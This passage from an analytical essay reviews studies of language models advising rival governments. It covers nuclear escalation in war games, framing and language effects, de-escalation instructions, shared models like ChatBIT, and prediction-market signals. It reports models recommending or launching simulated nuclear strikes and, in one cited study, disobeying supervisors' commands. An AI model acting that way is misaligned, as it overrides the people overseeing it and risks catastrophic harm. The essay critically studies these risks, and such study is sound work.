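GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's history of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched the attack that ended the game. A government could also wrongly expect restraint if it tested its rival's model without the deadline its rival faced.

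Payne's rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks. The games therefore show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a contest that rewards escalation, but are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

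The same model may advise two governments differently. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier study by Jensen and others in which seven models answered questions about 400 international scenarios. Their answers were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

A model's advice can also depend on the language used. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, recommended launching in nearly every condition. But when the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. In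 a further test with an English question, the model recommended launching in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. There were only 30 runs per condition. Still, a government that tried to predict its rival's advice by asking the same model in a different language could get the wrong answer.

### A common framing and the Greenland study

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight recent models took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds each. In every round, all six players simultaneously chose from eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military threats, economic pressure, aggressive public statements, and threats to leave the alliance.

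In the English-language games, 10.7 percent of actions were escalatory under a neutral description of the dispute. When the description presented American coercion as a real possibility, the figure rose to 28.6 percent. All eight models became more escalatory. On the study's index, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose by 0.015 and Kimi K2.6's by 0.183. When the description stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, 10.9 percent of actions were escalatory.

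In each game, different models played the six roles, but all of them received the same scenario description. The study therefore tested a shared briefing, not a shared adviser. The result suggests that a common framing can push rivals towards confrontation even when they use different models.

Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercive language. The comparison doesn't show this, because the 10.9 percent comes from games without the coercive framing. The games that mixed the framings are a better test. If the types of game were about equally common, the study's overall figures imply that roughly a quarter of actions in the mixed games were escalatory, much closer to the coercive rate than the legal one.

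The archive also includes games whose answers came from a stand-in program instead of a real model. By the study's own classification, 317 of the 2,572 English games used the stand-in and another 70 were uncertain, which together make up 15 percent of the sample. If these games were spread evenly across the framings, they couldn't account for the whole rise of 18 percentage points, even in the worst case, but the exact figures are unreliable.

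The same problem undermines the claim that the choice of model can determine whether an adviser sees a peaceful way for the United States to acquire Greenland. Only three models found one, in 58 games. But 49 of those games were in Danish or Chinese, and the study classified no game in either language as real. Adl and Williams also warn that a government that takes all its advice from one model would be relying on a single set of geopolitical assumptions, and they recommend using several models. That is sensible, although all eight models moved in the same direction in this study.

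### Reducing escalation by instruction

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple instructions could make a model more cautious. They adapted a 2024 war game by Rivera and others, in which all five models tended to escalate. Mistral 7B, a small open model, played all eight imaginary nations, choosing from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. They ran each treatment ten times.

| Treatment | Average escalation score | Change |
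|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Ask the model to balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reduce randomness to almost zero | 3.33 | −48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their evidence is thin, because they tested one small model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Instructions can also fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

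All eight nations received the same instruction, so none could take advantage of another's restraint. In Payne's games without deadlines, by contrast, GPT-5.2 was restrained while its rivals weren't, and it lost every time. A government might therefore remove a cautious instruction unless it knew that its rival had kept one. One possible advantage of a shared commercial model is that its provider could apply the instruction to both sides, but a government running an open model could delete it. Reducing randomness has a different drawback, since it makes the advice easier for a rival to predict.

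### What is known about governments' use

Elbaum and Panter reported in 2025 that American national security agencies had begun using language models, including business versions of public ones such as ChatGPT. Developers were also building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. A year later, Pozniak and Sania described AI as already part of foreign-policy work. Many early uses seemed administrative, but governments were increasingly exploring how to use AI for analysis, planning and decision support.

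Open models make it easy for rivals to build on the same system. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open model Llama. Later that year, Meta made Llama available to American defence and security agencies. This is the nearest documented case of rival states sharing a model, but as far as is publicly known, ChatBIT was a research project. There seems to be no public record of two rival governments taking advice from the same model in a crisis.

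Rival states might consult the same model without leaving a public record of it. Pozniak and Sania note that governments want to hide which models they use and for what, while suppliers have commercial reasons to stay quiet. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far states depend on the same systems. There is also little research to draw on, as Pozniak and Sania found only 12 relevant papers among the 79,954 they screened.

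Pozniak and Sania also warn that shared suppliers could cause ministries and allied governments to fail together. Suppose three allies ask the same model whether a neighbour's military exercise is a bluff, and all three get the answer yes. Their officials may treat the agreement as confirmation, although all three answers came from one source. Allies who compare conclusions would also need to compare their sources.

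### Prediction-market prices as a common signal

Rival governments can also share a forecast by watching the same prediction market, where the price of a contract implies the probability of an event. Because the price is public, each side knows that the other can see it, whereas both may receive the same private answer from a model without either knowing that the other has it. In the security dilemma above, a price implying a 40 percent chance that each side would arm could therefore make both arm.

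Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a market price can become self-fulfilling or self-defeating once people use it to coordinate. Nechepurenko suggests that donors, officials and journalists respond to prices more than ordinary voters do, and expects the effect to be strongest when a price change lasts and involves many traders. After the presidential debate of June 2024, Donald Trump's implied chance of winning rose by 11 points on Polymarket, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its earlier level. After the July attempt on his life, it rose by 11 points again, and the rise lasted.

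Nechepurenko combines these features in an index of how much influence a price change should have. The index gives a higher score when nearly all the trading is in one direction, on the grounds that this shows agreement among traders. Nechepurenko acknowledges that one-sided trading can also be a sign of manipulation in a market with little money in it. A state that wanted its rival to expect war could buy contracts through many accounts, and the index might rate the resulting price as credible. The scores are also illustrative, because Nechepurenko had to estimate some of the inputs.

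Governments have a reason not to treat the most prominent market price as the best one. Polymarket was the most visible platform in the 2024 election, and Nechepurenko cites research that found it the least accurate of those compared. A government that checks the price against its AI model may not be getting a second opinion, because a model that can search the web may have based its answer on the same price. The evidence on market prices comes mainly from that election and doesn't show that a price has ever caused or prevented a war.
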